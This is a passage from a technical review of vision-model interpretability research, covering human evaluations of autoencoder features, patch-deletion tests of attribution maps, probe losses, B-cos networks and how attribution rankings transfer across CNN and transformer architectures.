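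The supervised ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models of its size on localizability, plausibility and agreement, and the team reports these gaps as significant. The differences in plausibility are small in absolute terms but substantial when measured from the baseline of 0.19. ViT-B scored 0.083 above the baseline and SigLIP 0.063, about a quarter less.

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. The confidence ratings differ by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but a study that measured only confidence would have ranked DINOv2 first.

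The lead in localizability depends heavily on the attribution method. RISE heatmaps only estimate where a feature is, so the researchers rescored the same clicks with another method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell to 69.2, behind both DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2). DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom. The rank correlation between the RISE and HSIC rankings is 0.71. All scores fell, perhaps because participants had learned from RISE heatmaps what a feature looks like and were partly predicting RISE's output.

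DINOv3 and CLIP may be nearly as interpretable as the supervised ViT-B if judged by clicks alone. The descriptions are better evidence for a gap, because both supervised models also scored higher than all four foundation models when Colin and colleagues recomputed plausibility with six other image-text models.

It is harder to tell whether foundation-style pretraining causes the gap. The comparison at equal size includes only one supervised model, and another supervised recipe might score differently. ViT-S and ViT-B are 5.7 points apart on localizability, almost as far as ViT-B and CLIP (6.3 points). The test may also favour supervised models, because the photographs, the autoencoders' training data and the classification task used to choose features all come from ImageNet. The foundation models were trained on much broader data, and some of their clearest features may have little to do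 with ImageNet's classes.

The results also apply only to the last layer. In the nine-model study, the relationship between layer depth and human scores was strongest in the two CLIP models, so averaging over all layers could change CLIP's position in particular.

The differences might also come from the autoencoders. They reproduce about 71% to 72% of the variance in the two supervised models' activations, 73% in CLIP's and 80% to 90% in the other three models'. Colin and colleagues argue that poor reconstruction can't explain the gap, since the supervised models have the worst reconstructions and the best scores. But an autoencoder that leaves out more of a layer might leave out the parts that are hardest to understand. Across the six models, the linear correlation between reconstruction quality and localizability is −0.76. This could easily be a coincidence with so few models, but it is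 a reason to repeat the test with equally good reconstructions.

An autoencoder can also learn different features when training starts from different random weights. To check this, the team trained a second autoencoder for each model and looked for close matches between the two sets of features. About half of the features in CLIP and DINOv3 had a match, compared with 84% in DINOv2. When only matched features were counted, no model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead of the other four. Unstable features therefore don't seem to explain the ranking.

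### Accuracy, locality and human similarity judgments

Colin and colleagues next looked for properties that correlate with a high score. Three of them are measures of capability: ImageNet accuracy, segmentation (labelling every pixel with a category) and object grouping (identifying which patches belong to the same object).

**Locality** is how much a feature's activation is confined to a small part of the image. The researchers measured locality by applying the Hoyer index to the pixels of each feature's RISE heatmaps. A heatmap with a single bright pixel scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.

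The study also measured how well the models agree with people's similarity judgments, which were collected by showing people three pictures and having them pick the odd one out. Coarse judgments compare very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine judgments compare closely related images. The table shows the reported correlations across the six models.

| Property | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
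|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Object grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine similarity | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

Only the correlations for locality and coarse similarity are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability, and that models are easier to understand if their features are confined to small regions of an image and their representations follow the broad categories people use. They suggest training models for both properties. They cite DINOv3, whose training promotes local features, as a capable model that is also fairly interpretable.

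The conclusion about capability is too strong. With six models, a linear correlation must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant. For the correlation of −0.48 between accuracy and localizability, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off or none. All six coefficients for accuracy and segmentation are negative. The correlation of −0.48 is also close to the −0.54 that Zimmermann and colleagues found between accuracy and the MIS in their much larger survey.

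The study also calls its coefficients Spearman correlations, but at least some of them are linear. This can be checked against the values for each model that Colin, Oliver and Serre give in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Localizability | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with coarse judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
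| ViT-S | 80.3 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0% | 41.9% |

The linear correlations with localizability are −0.48 for accuracy and 0.84 for coarse similarity, as reported. The rank correlations are about −0.75 and 0.77, and neither is significant. By rank, accuracy is about as closely related to localizability as coarse similarity is, but in the opposite direction, so the rank correlations no longer show that one property predicts interpretability and the other doesn't.

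The same mistake probably affects the locality figures. For six models without ties, Spearman's correlation equals 1 − Σd²/35, and Σd² is always even. The highest possible values are therefore 1, 0.943 and 0.886, so 0.91 and 0.99 are impossible unless two models are tied.

Colin and colleagues computed 33 correlations, including those in the appendices, and seven were significant at the 5% level. One or two would be expected by chance if none of the measures were related. Only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for 33 tests. The evidence for coarse similarity is weaker because, on a second set of coarse judgments, the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.71 and none was significant.

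The relationship between locality and localizability may be partly an artifact of the method. The study uses RISE heatmaps to measure a feature's locality, give participants hints and determine which clicks are correct. If RISE produces blurry maps for some models, those models will get low locality scores, and their features will also be harder to work out from the hints. Plausibility depends less directly on the heatmaps, although participants see them before writing their descriptions. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no clear relationship between localised activation and human scores for units within single models, so locality may be related to human scores only when comparing whole models.

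### Fine-tuning DINOv2 on human judgments

Comparing a model with a modified version of itself gives better evidence about causes than comparing six models that differ in many ways. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used the click task to compare DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned on people's fine-grained similarity judgments. They also tested DINOv3, and analysed answers from 119 participants.

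| Model | Localizability | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with fine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 84.0% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 86.8 | 77.0% | 95.5% |

Fine-tuning raised localizability by 15.6 points, to about the level of the supervised ViT-B. Fine-tuning can therefore make a foundation model's features much easier to locate without replacing its original pretraining. The gain came from fine-grained judgments, the kind that showed no significant correlation with interpretability in the six-model study. The untuned models all agreed with people on 83% to 88% of these judgments, and this narrow range may have hidden an effect.

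The fine-tuning that produced this improvement also lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. Colin and colleagues found that the new features covered smaller regions and relied less on the surrounding scene, but were visually less rich. They suggest that the loss of context may explain the drop in accuracy. The results fit their idea that locality makes features easier to understand, but also suggest that there can be a trade-off with capability. Because the fine-tuning changed both locality and similarity to human judgments, we can't tell which of them helped. Clicks alone also don't show whether people could describe the new features better.

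DINOv3 is weaker evidence that a model can have local features without losing accuracy. Its median was 6.9 points higher than DINOv2's at the same accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant in this experiment.

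## Deleting image patches to check attribution maps across network designs

Colin and colleagues' click task relied on RISE heatmaps, but a heatmap can misrepresent the model. Researchers usually check a heatmap by deleting parts of the image and seeing how the model's output changes.

### Why ordinary deletion tests cannot compare models

*Learn to Rank* (2026) defines the two common tests, deletion and insertion. A deletion test removes pixels from highest attribution to lowest and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map is good, the probability falls quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise quickly. Some researchers instead delete the pixels with the lowest attribution first and look for a slow fall. *DAVE* (2026) uses this version to test maps for ViTs.

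An image with blacked-out patches looks unlike anything in the training data, so if the probability falls, the model may have lost important information or may be reacting to the blacked-out patches themselves. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that a CNN needs some value at every pixel, whereas a ViT can leave out the tokens of the deleted patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked photographs that ViTs still classify correctly when the masked tokens are left out, but that ResNet-50 mistakes for other, plausible classes.

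The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on one ResNet-50 and found that their ranking in the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement. This happens even in a linear model, whose output is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, which is what Input×Gradient computes. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output in proportion to wᵢ alone, which is the gradient that saliency uses. Each replacement therefore favours a different method.

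Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the images were far from natural. None of the existing fill methods that Picard and colleagues tried removed the information without producing unnatural images, and neither did inpainting with a generative model. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes avoiding this problem by filling the hole with pixels from a paired source image, but ordinary photographs have no such pair.

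Comparing models is also difficult because the deletion score depends on how confident their outputs are. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and the correct one leads by 4 points before a deletion and by 2 points after it. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Halving both class scores doesn't change the model's predictions or the order in which it ranks the pixels, but the probability now falls from 0.88 to 0.73. This larger drop makes the less confident model's map appear better.

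An older remedy for the unnatural images, from Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the pixels that a method marks as important from the training images too, and then retrain the model. This requires a different model for each attribution method. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain in *F-Fidelity* that it can also leak information, because the pattern of the holes may reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird.

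### One missing patch at a time

To avoid these problems, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) introduces the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), which divides each image into a 4 by 4 grid of square patches.

1. Fine-tune the model on ImageNet for 30 epochs. In half of the training images, replace one random patch with zeros.
2. Compute the attribution map of a test image and add up its values within each patch.
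3. Delete each patch in turn and record how far the score of the true class drops. This is the raw score (the logit), before its conversion to a probability.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 attribution sums and the 16 drops.
5. Average the correlations over the ImageNet validation images.

In symbols,

IDSDS = (1/N) Σ ρ(Aₙ, Dₙ),

where Aₙ is the list of attribution sums for image n, Dₙ is the list of drops, and ρ is Spearman's correlation.

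The fine-tuning adapts the model to images with a missing patch. Half of the training images stay intact because the test compares each of the 16 damaged versions with the intact image, and so gives intact and damaged images equal weight. The missing patch is chosen at random, so the hole contains no information about the class.

Here is an example with four patches instead of 16.

| Patch | Attribution | Rank | Drop | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
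|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0.2 | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (4 × 15) = 0.2. The map correctly ranks the most important patch first, but it ranks the bottom right patch second although the model hardly uses it. Doubling or halving all the model's scores would change the drops but not their order, so ρ would stay at 0.2.

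A random map scores 0 on average, but with 16 patches its score on a single image has a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26. A method that averages 0.25 over 50,000 images is certainly better than chance, but a random map could easily score that high on any one image.

The ranking of attribution methods stayed stable when Hesse and colleagues changed the details of the test. Its rank correlation with the standard version was 0.93 for 4 patches, 0.90 for 64 patches, 0.99 for random fillings and 0.96 for blurred ones. Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds gave correlations of at least 0.996. These checks cover the ranking of attribution methods, so they don't show that the ranking of network designs is equally stable.

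### Method scores on ResNet-50

The study covers 23 attribution methods. The table compares the scores of five of them on ResNet-50 in three tests. "Single deletion" is the IDSDS without fine-tuning. Higher scores are better in all three tests, but the incremental test has its own scale, so only the order of the methods can be compared with the other two.

| Method | Incremental deletion | Single deletion | IDSDS |
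|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Saliency | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, here random noise, to the real image. Grad-CAM weights each channel in the last convolutional layer by its influence on the class score and adds up the weighted channel maps. Grad-CAM has a clear lead in both tests without fine-tuning but falls slightly behind Integrated Gradients with fine-tuning. Some of its lead may therefore have come from how a network that hasn't been fine-tuned reacts to deleted patches.

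The best general-purpose method reaches only 0.255, and RISE reaches 0.131. RISE's result is for class scores in a CNN, and it may do better or worse on sparse features in a ViT. Still, the low result is a reason not to treat RISE heatmaps as ground truth in the click task.

### Which designs have more accurate maps

Hesse and colleagues compared designs by running many attribution methods on each network and checking whether most methods scored higher or lower. The table shows the direction of each change and the ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning.

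| Change of design | IDSDS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Higher | 76.9% to 72.1% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | Lower | 76.9% to 82.7% |
| ResNet from 18 to 152 layers | Lower | 70.6% to 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 to Wide ResNet-50 | Lower for almost all methods | 76.9% to 78.5% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | Higher for all methods | 76.9% to 75.1% |
| The same network without bias terms as well | Higher for almost all methods | 75.1% to 73.3% |

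The results for depth, batch normalisation and bias terms were the same when the researchers repeated these comparisons on VGG networks.

A bias term is a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the image shows. It contributes to the class score but does not come from any pixel, so an attribution map cannot show it. Batch normalisation also includes a bias, which may partly explain why removing batch normalisation helps. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) found that batch normalisation generally adds fine-grained variation to gradient maps, which could also make them less accurate. On a quite different measure of interpretability, Bau and colleagues had found that batch normalisation lowers the number of units that match labelled concepts.

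In the survey of 835 models, units in wider layers were slightly easier to interpret, but in the patch-deletion test the wider ResNet has less accurate attribution maps.

In every row of the table, accuracy and the IDSDS move in opposite directions. Hesse and colleagues also plotted each model's best score against its accuracy and found a negative relation, which they describe as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. "Large-scale" overstates a comparison of about a dozen models, most of them variants of ResNet. Still, accuracy also correlates negatively with the Machine Interpretability Score.

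### BagNet and B-cos networks

BagNet-33 (0.797) and a B-cos ResNet-50 (0.314), both designed to be easy to explain, scored higher than any attribution method did on the standard ResNet-50.

BagNet-33 is a CNN that processes the image in windows of 33 by 33 pixels. It scores each window separately for every class and averages the results. A map of the window scores therefore shows exactly how the class score was computed, and deleting a patch affects only the windows that overlap it. Most of these windows extend beyond the patch, and a blank window can still contribute to a class score, so even BagNet falls short of 1. Using such small windows lowers the network's accuracy, which was 64.2% on ImageNet before the fine-tuning and 68.4% after it.

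A B-cos network keeps a familiar architecture but replaces the weighted sums in its layers. An ordinary unit computes wᵀx from its weights w and input x. A B-cos unit computes

|cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ · ŵᵀx,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and B is usually 2. Take an input of length 1. If it points in the same direction as the weights, both ŵᵀx and the B-cos output are 1. If it is 60 degrees away, ŵᵀx is 0.5 but the B-cos output is only 0.25. To produce large outputs, the network has to learn weights that resemble the patterns it looks for.

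For any given image, the whole network is then equivalent to a single matrix W(x), with y = W(x)x. This matrix gives each pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. The developers call such explanations faithful by design, yet the B-cos network's IDSDS is only 0.314. Because the matrix depends on the image, deleting a patch also changes how much the remaining pixels contribute. Contributions that are exact for the full image can therefore be poor predictors of what happens when part of the image is missing.

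BagNet does so much better because its windows don't interact. Networks that add up local evidence seem to have an advantage on the IDSDS over networks that combine distant parts of an image, as a ViT does from its first layer.

### Does fine-tuning change the model?

The IDSDS is computed on a fine-tuned copy of each model, so it is informative about the original only if the two work in much the same way. Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed accuracy on intact images by at most 1.3 points in the listed models, except for BagNet, which gained 4.2. The probability of the true class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For Grad-CAM maps, the corresponding differences were 0.047 and 0.193. Randomly chosen channels responded to much the same images before and after fine-tuning.

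These checks are reassuring but lenient, because two different architectures should differ more than two versions of the same network, even if fine-tuning had changed that network considerably. A stricter comparison would use a ResNet-50 trained for 30 more epochs on images without missing patches. The similarity figures also cover only two CNNs and no transformer.

Fine-tuning certainly reduced the accuracy lost when the most damaging patch was deleted from each image, which is close to what the test measures. The loss fell from 34 percentage points to 23 in ResNet-50 and from 24 to 18 in ViT-B/16. Some of the original loss must have been a reaction to the hole, and the fine-tuning was meant to remove that reaction. But the networks may also have learned to rely less on any single patch, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

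Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence for the general approach. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then used it to rank attribution maps that they had degraded by known amounts. Their rankings were closer to the correct order than those from earlier tests. Without the fine-tuning, a deletion test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth.

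This difficulty disappears if people use the fine-tuned model itself. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this with a language model, fine-tuning it to handle missing words without losing performance on any of 16 datasets. The same would be possible with image classifiers, since fine-tuning leaves their accuracy almost unchanged. The approach is less useful for ranking the public models as they are.

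### A low score may be the method's fault

On the same fine-tuned ResNet-50, scores range from −0.005 for a smoothed version of Input×Gradient to 0.255 for Integrated Gradients. The score depends heavily on the attribution method, so a single method's score is not a good measure of how interpretable the network is.

Every model has an attribution map with a perfect score. Deleting the 16 patches one at a time and using the resulting drops as the attributions gives a correlation of 1 by construction, and this takes only 17 runs of the network per image. A low IDSDS means that the tested methods failed to predict these drops, so the score depends on both the methods and the network.

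*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) lists several reasons gradient methods can fail, including saturation and interactions between features. Suppose either of a dog's ears is enough for a network to give "dog" the full score. A small change to one ear doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero at both. Deleting one ear doesn't affect it either, so both ears look unimportant, even though deleting both would make the score collapse. The IDSDS can't detect this because it never deletes two patches at once. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit on the grounds that any explanation simpler than the network has to leave something out.

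The study uses 23 attribution methods so that its conclusions depend less on any one of them. If most methods score lower on a deeper network, the cause is probably the depth. This argument is reasonable for comparisons between similar ResNets, but many of the methods are variants of a few gradient techniques and may share their weaknesses. The argument is less convincing for ViT-B/16, because most attribution methods were developed on CNNs. A method made for transformers tied with Integrated Gradients for first place on ViT-B/16, but a better one could still raise the network's score. The methods may also rank differently on hybrids and newer transformers.

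### The training of the final classifier

Self-supervised models need an added classification head. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that how this head is trained can change the attribution maps dramatically, even when the rest of the network stays frozen. They call the head a probe, and in most of their experiments it is a single linear layer.

The researchers measure localisation with the grid pointing game. They put nine images of different classes into a 3 by 3 grid and compute an attribution map for each class in turn. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the image of that class. A uniform map would score one ninth, or 11%.

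Most researchers train probes with the cross-entropy loss, which turns the class scores yₖ into probabilities

p_c = exp(y_c) / Σ exp(yₖ).

Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Suppose a picture shows a dog on grass, and the only classes are "dog" and "cat". In the first probe, the dog's pixels add 2 to the "dog" score and the grass adds nothing. The second probe is the same except that the grass adds 3 to both scores. The "dog" and "cat" scores are 2 and 0 with the first probe and 5 and 3 with the second, so both probes give "dog" a probability of 88%. But the first probe's map for "dog" lies entirely on the dog, while 60% of the second probe's map lies on the grass. Gairola and colleagues built a pair of equivalent probes like this for a real network, and one scored 65.7% in the grid game while the other scored 11.9%.

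Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A probe that adds 3 to the "cat" score whenever an image contains grass is therefore penalized on every picture of a dog on grass, so training pushes it towards evidence specific to the class. The table shows grid scores for ResNet-50 backbones. The standard networks are explained with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the class score back through the layers, and the B-cos networks with their built-in explanations. MoCov2 and BYOL are self-supervised recipes from the same period as DINO.

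| Backbone training | Standard, cross-entropy | Standard, binary | B-cos, cross-entropy | B-cos, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 43% | 80% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | – | – |
| Supervised | 9% | 32% | 15% | 87% |

The choice of loss changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in the standard networks with reported figures. Among the B-cos networks, supervised training comes last with one loss and first with the other, so the final layer alone can change how training recipes rank by their maps.

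Gairola and colleagues conclude that the probe matters more than the pretraining, but their results for standard networks don't fully support this. The binary loss adds 18 to 40 points, while the backbones differ by 43 points with one loss and 60 with the other, and their order is the same with both. That order does depend on the attribution method. With the binary loss, DINO leads BYOL by 26 points under LRP, but BYOL leads 83% to 70% under Integrated Gradients.

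The gains were smaller in ViT-B/16. With one attribution method made for transformers, the binary loss added 16 points for a supervised backbone, 12 for DINO and 4 for MoCov3. With two other methods, it added between 0.4 and 5.3 points. Even in standard ResNets, Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient did not consistently improve on self-supervised backbones.

Correctness improved less consistently than localisation. In the deletion tests on standard ResNets, the binary loss consistently improved only the LRP maps, and results for the other methods were mixed. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a ResNet-50 trained on brain scans to give consistent Grad-CAM maps. The share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to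 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third test showed no change.

The arbitrary shifts in cross-entropy models also affect the IDSDS, because it measures drops in the raw class score. In the dog-on-grass example, deleting the grass lowers the "dog" score by 3 with one probe and by nothing with the other, although the predicted probability stays the same in both. The map that favours the grass is correct for its probe, so it would score well. The overall scale of a model's scores does not affect the IDSDS, but these shifts do, and they may differ between networks for no important reason. Measuring each class score relative to the average over all classes would remove them.

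### Converting pretrained models to B-cos networks

B-cos networks originally had to be trained from scratch, but Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) found in *B-cosification* that existing models can be converted. An ordinary layer is nearly a B-cos layer with B = 1 and a bias term, so the conversion keeps the pretrained weights, sets B to 2, deletes the biases and fine-tunes the network for up to 90 epochs.

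The table gives ImageNet accuracy and grid scores for four CNNs. V1 and V2 are two public sets of ResNet-50 weights, and V2 was trained longer and with heavier augmentation. The middle column shows the standard network's accuracy after the same additional training without conversion.

| Model | Original accuracy | Standard, trained further | Converted | Original localisation | Converted localisation |
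|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 71.5% | 21.2% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-50 V1 | 76.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 24.8% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 80.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 24.2% | 91.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 20.2% | 91.2% |

Three of the four converted networks are more accurate than the originals, but the middle column shows that this gain comes from the extra training. The extra training also accounts for most of the V2 network's loss of 3.6 points. The standard version loses 3.2 points under the same fine-tuning, which evidently undoes some of the benefit of the better original recipe. Conversion itself lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 points in these CNNs. The drop was larger in small transformers, at 2.8 points for the smallest ViT, but only 0.5 for ViT-B.

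The localisation gains are large, but the starting values are low, partly because they come from applying B-cos-style explanations to ordinary networks, where such explanations work badly. Arya and colleagues also tried six common attribution methods on two of the original networks, and all six did worse than the converted networks' own explanations.

Small design details had large effects. B-cos networks leave out batch normalisation's mean subtraction. Putting it back into the converted ResNet-18 lowered localisation from 86.8% to 28.8% and accuracy by only half a point. Keeping the bias terms lowered ResNet-18's localisation to 46.8% but made almost no difference in ResNet-50 V1, so how much biases harm attribution maps evidently depends on the network.

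After conversion, the original training recipe hardly affected localisation. ResNet-50s that started from V1, V2, CLIP and DINO weights all scored between 90.9% and 92.4%, and one that started from random weights scored 88.8%. Someone who is able to fine-tune a model might therefore choose a pretrained one for its accuracy and fine-tune it afterwards to get localised maps.

However, the maps explain the converted network, which can differ from the original in ways that ImageNet accuracy doesn't show. Arya and colleagues also converted a CLIP ResNet-50, using ImageNet pictures to train it to reproduce the original's image representations. Its accuracy on ImageNet without labelled examples was 59%, close to the original's 60%, but accuracy fell from 54% to 37% on a dataset of car models and from 35% to 21% on German traffic signs.

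## Whether rankings of attribution methods carry over from CNNs to transformers and hybrids

Hesse and colleagues may have found lower patch-deletion scores on ViT-B/16 because the attribution methods were developed on CNNs, not because of the network itself. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the methods that do well on a CNN also do well on other architectures. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained timm networks, using 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel masks for the objects. They measured the heatmaps' faithfulness, localisation, robustness to noise, concentration and computing time.

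ResNet-50 was the only CNN tested. The other models were ViT-B/16, Swin-B, the hybrid MobileViT-v2 and four newer transformers (PVT-v2, MaxViT, and EfficientViT in sizes B1 and B2). PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of patches that attention draws on. MaxViT computes attention within small blocks and across a sparse grid that spans the image. EfficientViT uses linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than to its square.

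### How the methods work and what a new design breaks

Gradient methods such as saliency, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients use the class score's sensitivity to each pixel. The benchmark also includes SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; VarGrad, which takes the gradient's variance over those copies; and GradientSHAP, which uses random reference images. These methods work best if the gradient varies smoothly across the image. In a transformer, the edges of the patches or of Swin's attention windows can show up in the attribution map. *DAVE* reports such grid patterns in the maps of earlier methods on several ViTs.

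Class-activation methods combine the channels of one late layer. Grad-CAM gives channel k, with activation map Aᵏ, the weight

αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏ over all positions,

where y is the class score. The heatmap is Σ αₖAᵏ with negative values set to zero. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last layer over the image and then applies a linear layer, so y is a weighted sum of these activations. The map then shows, up to a constant factor, how much each position adds to the score. In a standard ViT, the head uses only the class token, so the patch vectors that leave the last layer have a gradient of zero. Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer, where y is no longer a simple sum.

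Attention methods follow the flow of information between patches. Attention rollout combines the layers' average attention matrices Aₗ by the rule

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I)Rₗ₋₁,

starting from the identity matrix I. Adding I accounts for the shortcut connections. The class token's row of the final matrix is the heatmap. This requires a class token and an attention matrix for the whole image, and only ViT-B/16 has both. AttnLRP traces the class score back through the attention layers, but its published rules cover only standard attention, so Nishankar's team ran it only on ViT-B/16 too.

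Perturbation methods hide parts of the image and record the change in output. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image, RISE uses random masks, and LIME hides random segments and fits a linear model to the results. These methods run on any network, but their results, like those of deletion tests, depend on how the network reacts to hidden regions.

### Grad-CAM in the pointing game

In the pointing game, a heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the box around the object. The chance level here is about 0.59, the average share of the image that the boxes cover.

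The mask-based version, called the energy-based pointing game, measures the share of all attribution that falls on the object's own pixels:

Σ(attribution inside the mask) / Σ(attribution in the whole image).

A uniform map would score 0.18, because the masks cover 18% of the image on average. The table compares four methods on the two tests.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM++, box | SmoothGrad, box | Grad-CAM, mask | VarGrad, mask |
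|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

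Grad-CAM scores 0.98 on ResNet-50 but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, slightly below chance. It does well on most of the other transformers and on the hybrid, so it doesn't fail on all networks with attention.

The box test is too easy to show how good the successful maps are. Eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 score at least 0.92, because a compact map near the centre will nearly always hit a large central box. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel is always inside the box, but only 51% of the attribution is on the object. When maps are scored against masks, VarGrad scores higher than Grad-CAM on three networks and ties with it on two.

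Some of Grad-CAM's loss comes from its low resolution. Its map for Swin-B, PVT-v2 or MaxViT has 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide after enlargement. A cell that crosses the object's outline puts attribution on the background even if the network used only the object. But resolution can't explain the failure on EfficientViT, whose last layer has the same resolution.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which they think spreads information over the whole image. On 20 images, the activity in EfficientViT's last layer varied much less across the image than in Swin's (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56). This explanation is incomplete, since Grad-CAM scores 0.93 on ViT-B/16, which also mixes information globally, and 1.00 on MobileViT-v2, which has its own form of attention with linear complexity. The researchers used one standard layer per network and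 didn't search for a better one, so another layer of EfficientViT might give a usable map.

### How far the rankings agree

Nishankar and colleagues measured transfer by computing, for every pair of networks, the rank correlation between the methods' box scores on the two networks. The average was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Shuffled rankings averaged 0.00, so the agreement is real but weak. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

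The average obscures a difference between EfficientViT and all the other models. Readers can also use the published scores to recalculate the correlations without the two class-activation methods.

| Networks compared | All 11 methods | Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Pairs without EfficientViT | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| EfficientViT with the other six | −0.02 | 0.53 |
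| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B1 | −0.15 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

Two of the eleven methods cause much of the disagreement. The other nine rank in nearly the same order on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the pair that the study presents as its example of poor transfer. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings from CNNs don't reliably transfer to transformers. This is well supported for class-activation methods, but the scores show moderate transfer for the other methods, and a network's family is a poor predictor of how well their rankings transfer.

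Mask scores show the same pattern. For the six gradient and class-activation methods that have them, the correlation averages 0.79 among the networks other than EfficientViT but is −0.09 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

### Robustness and faithfulness

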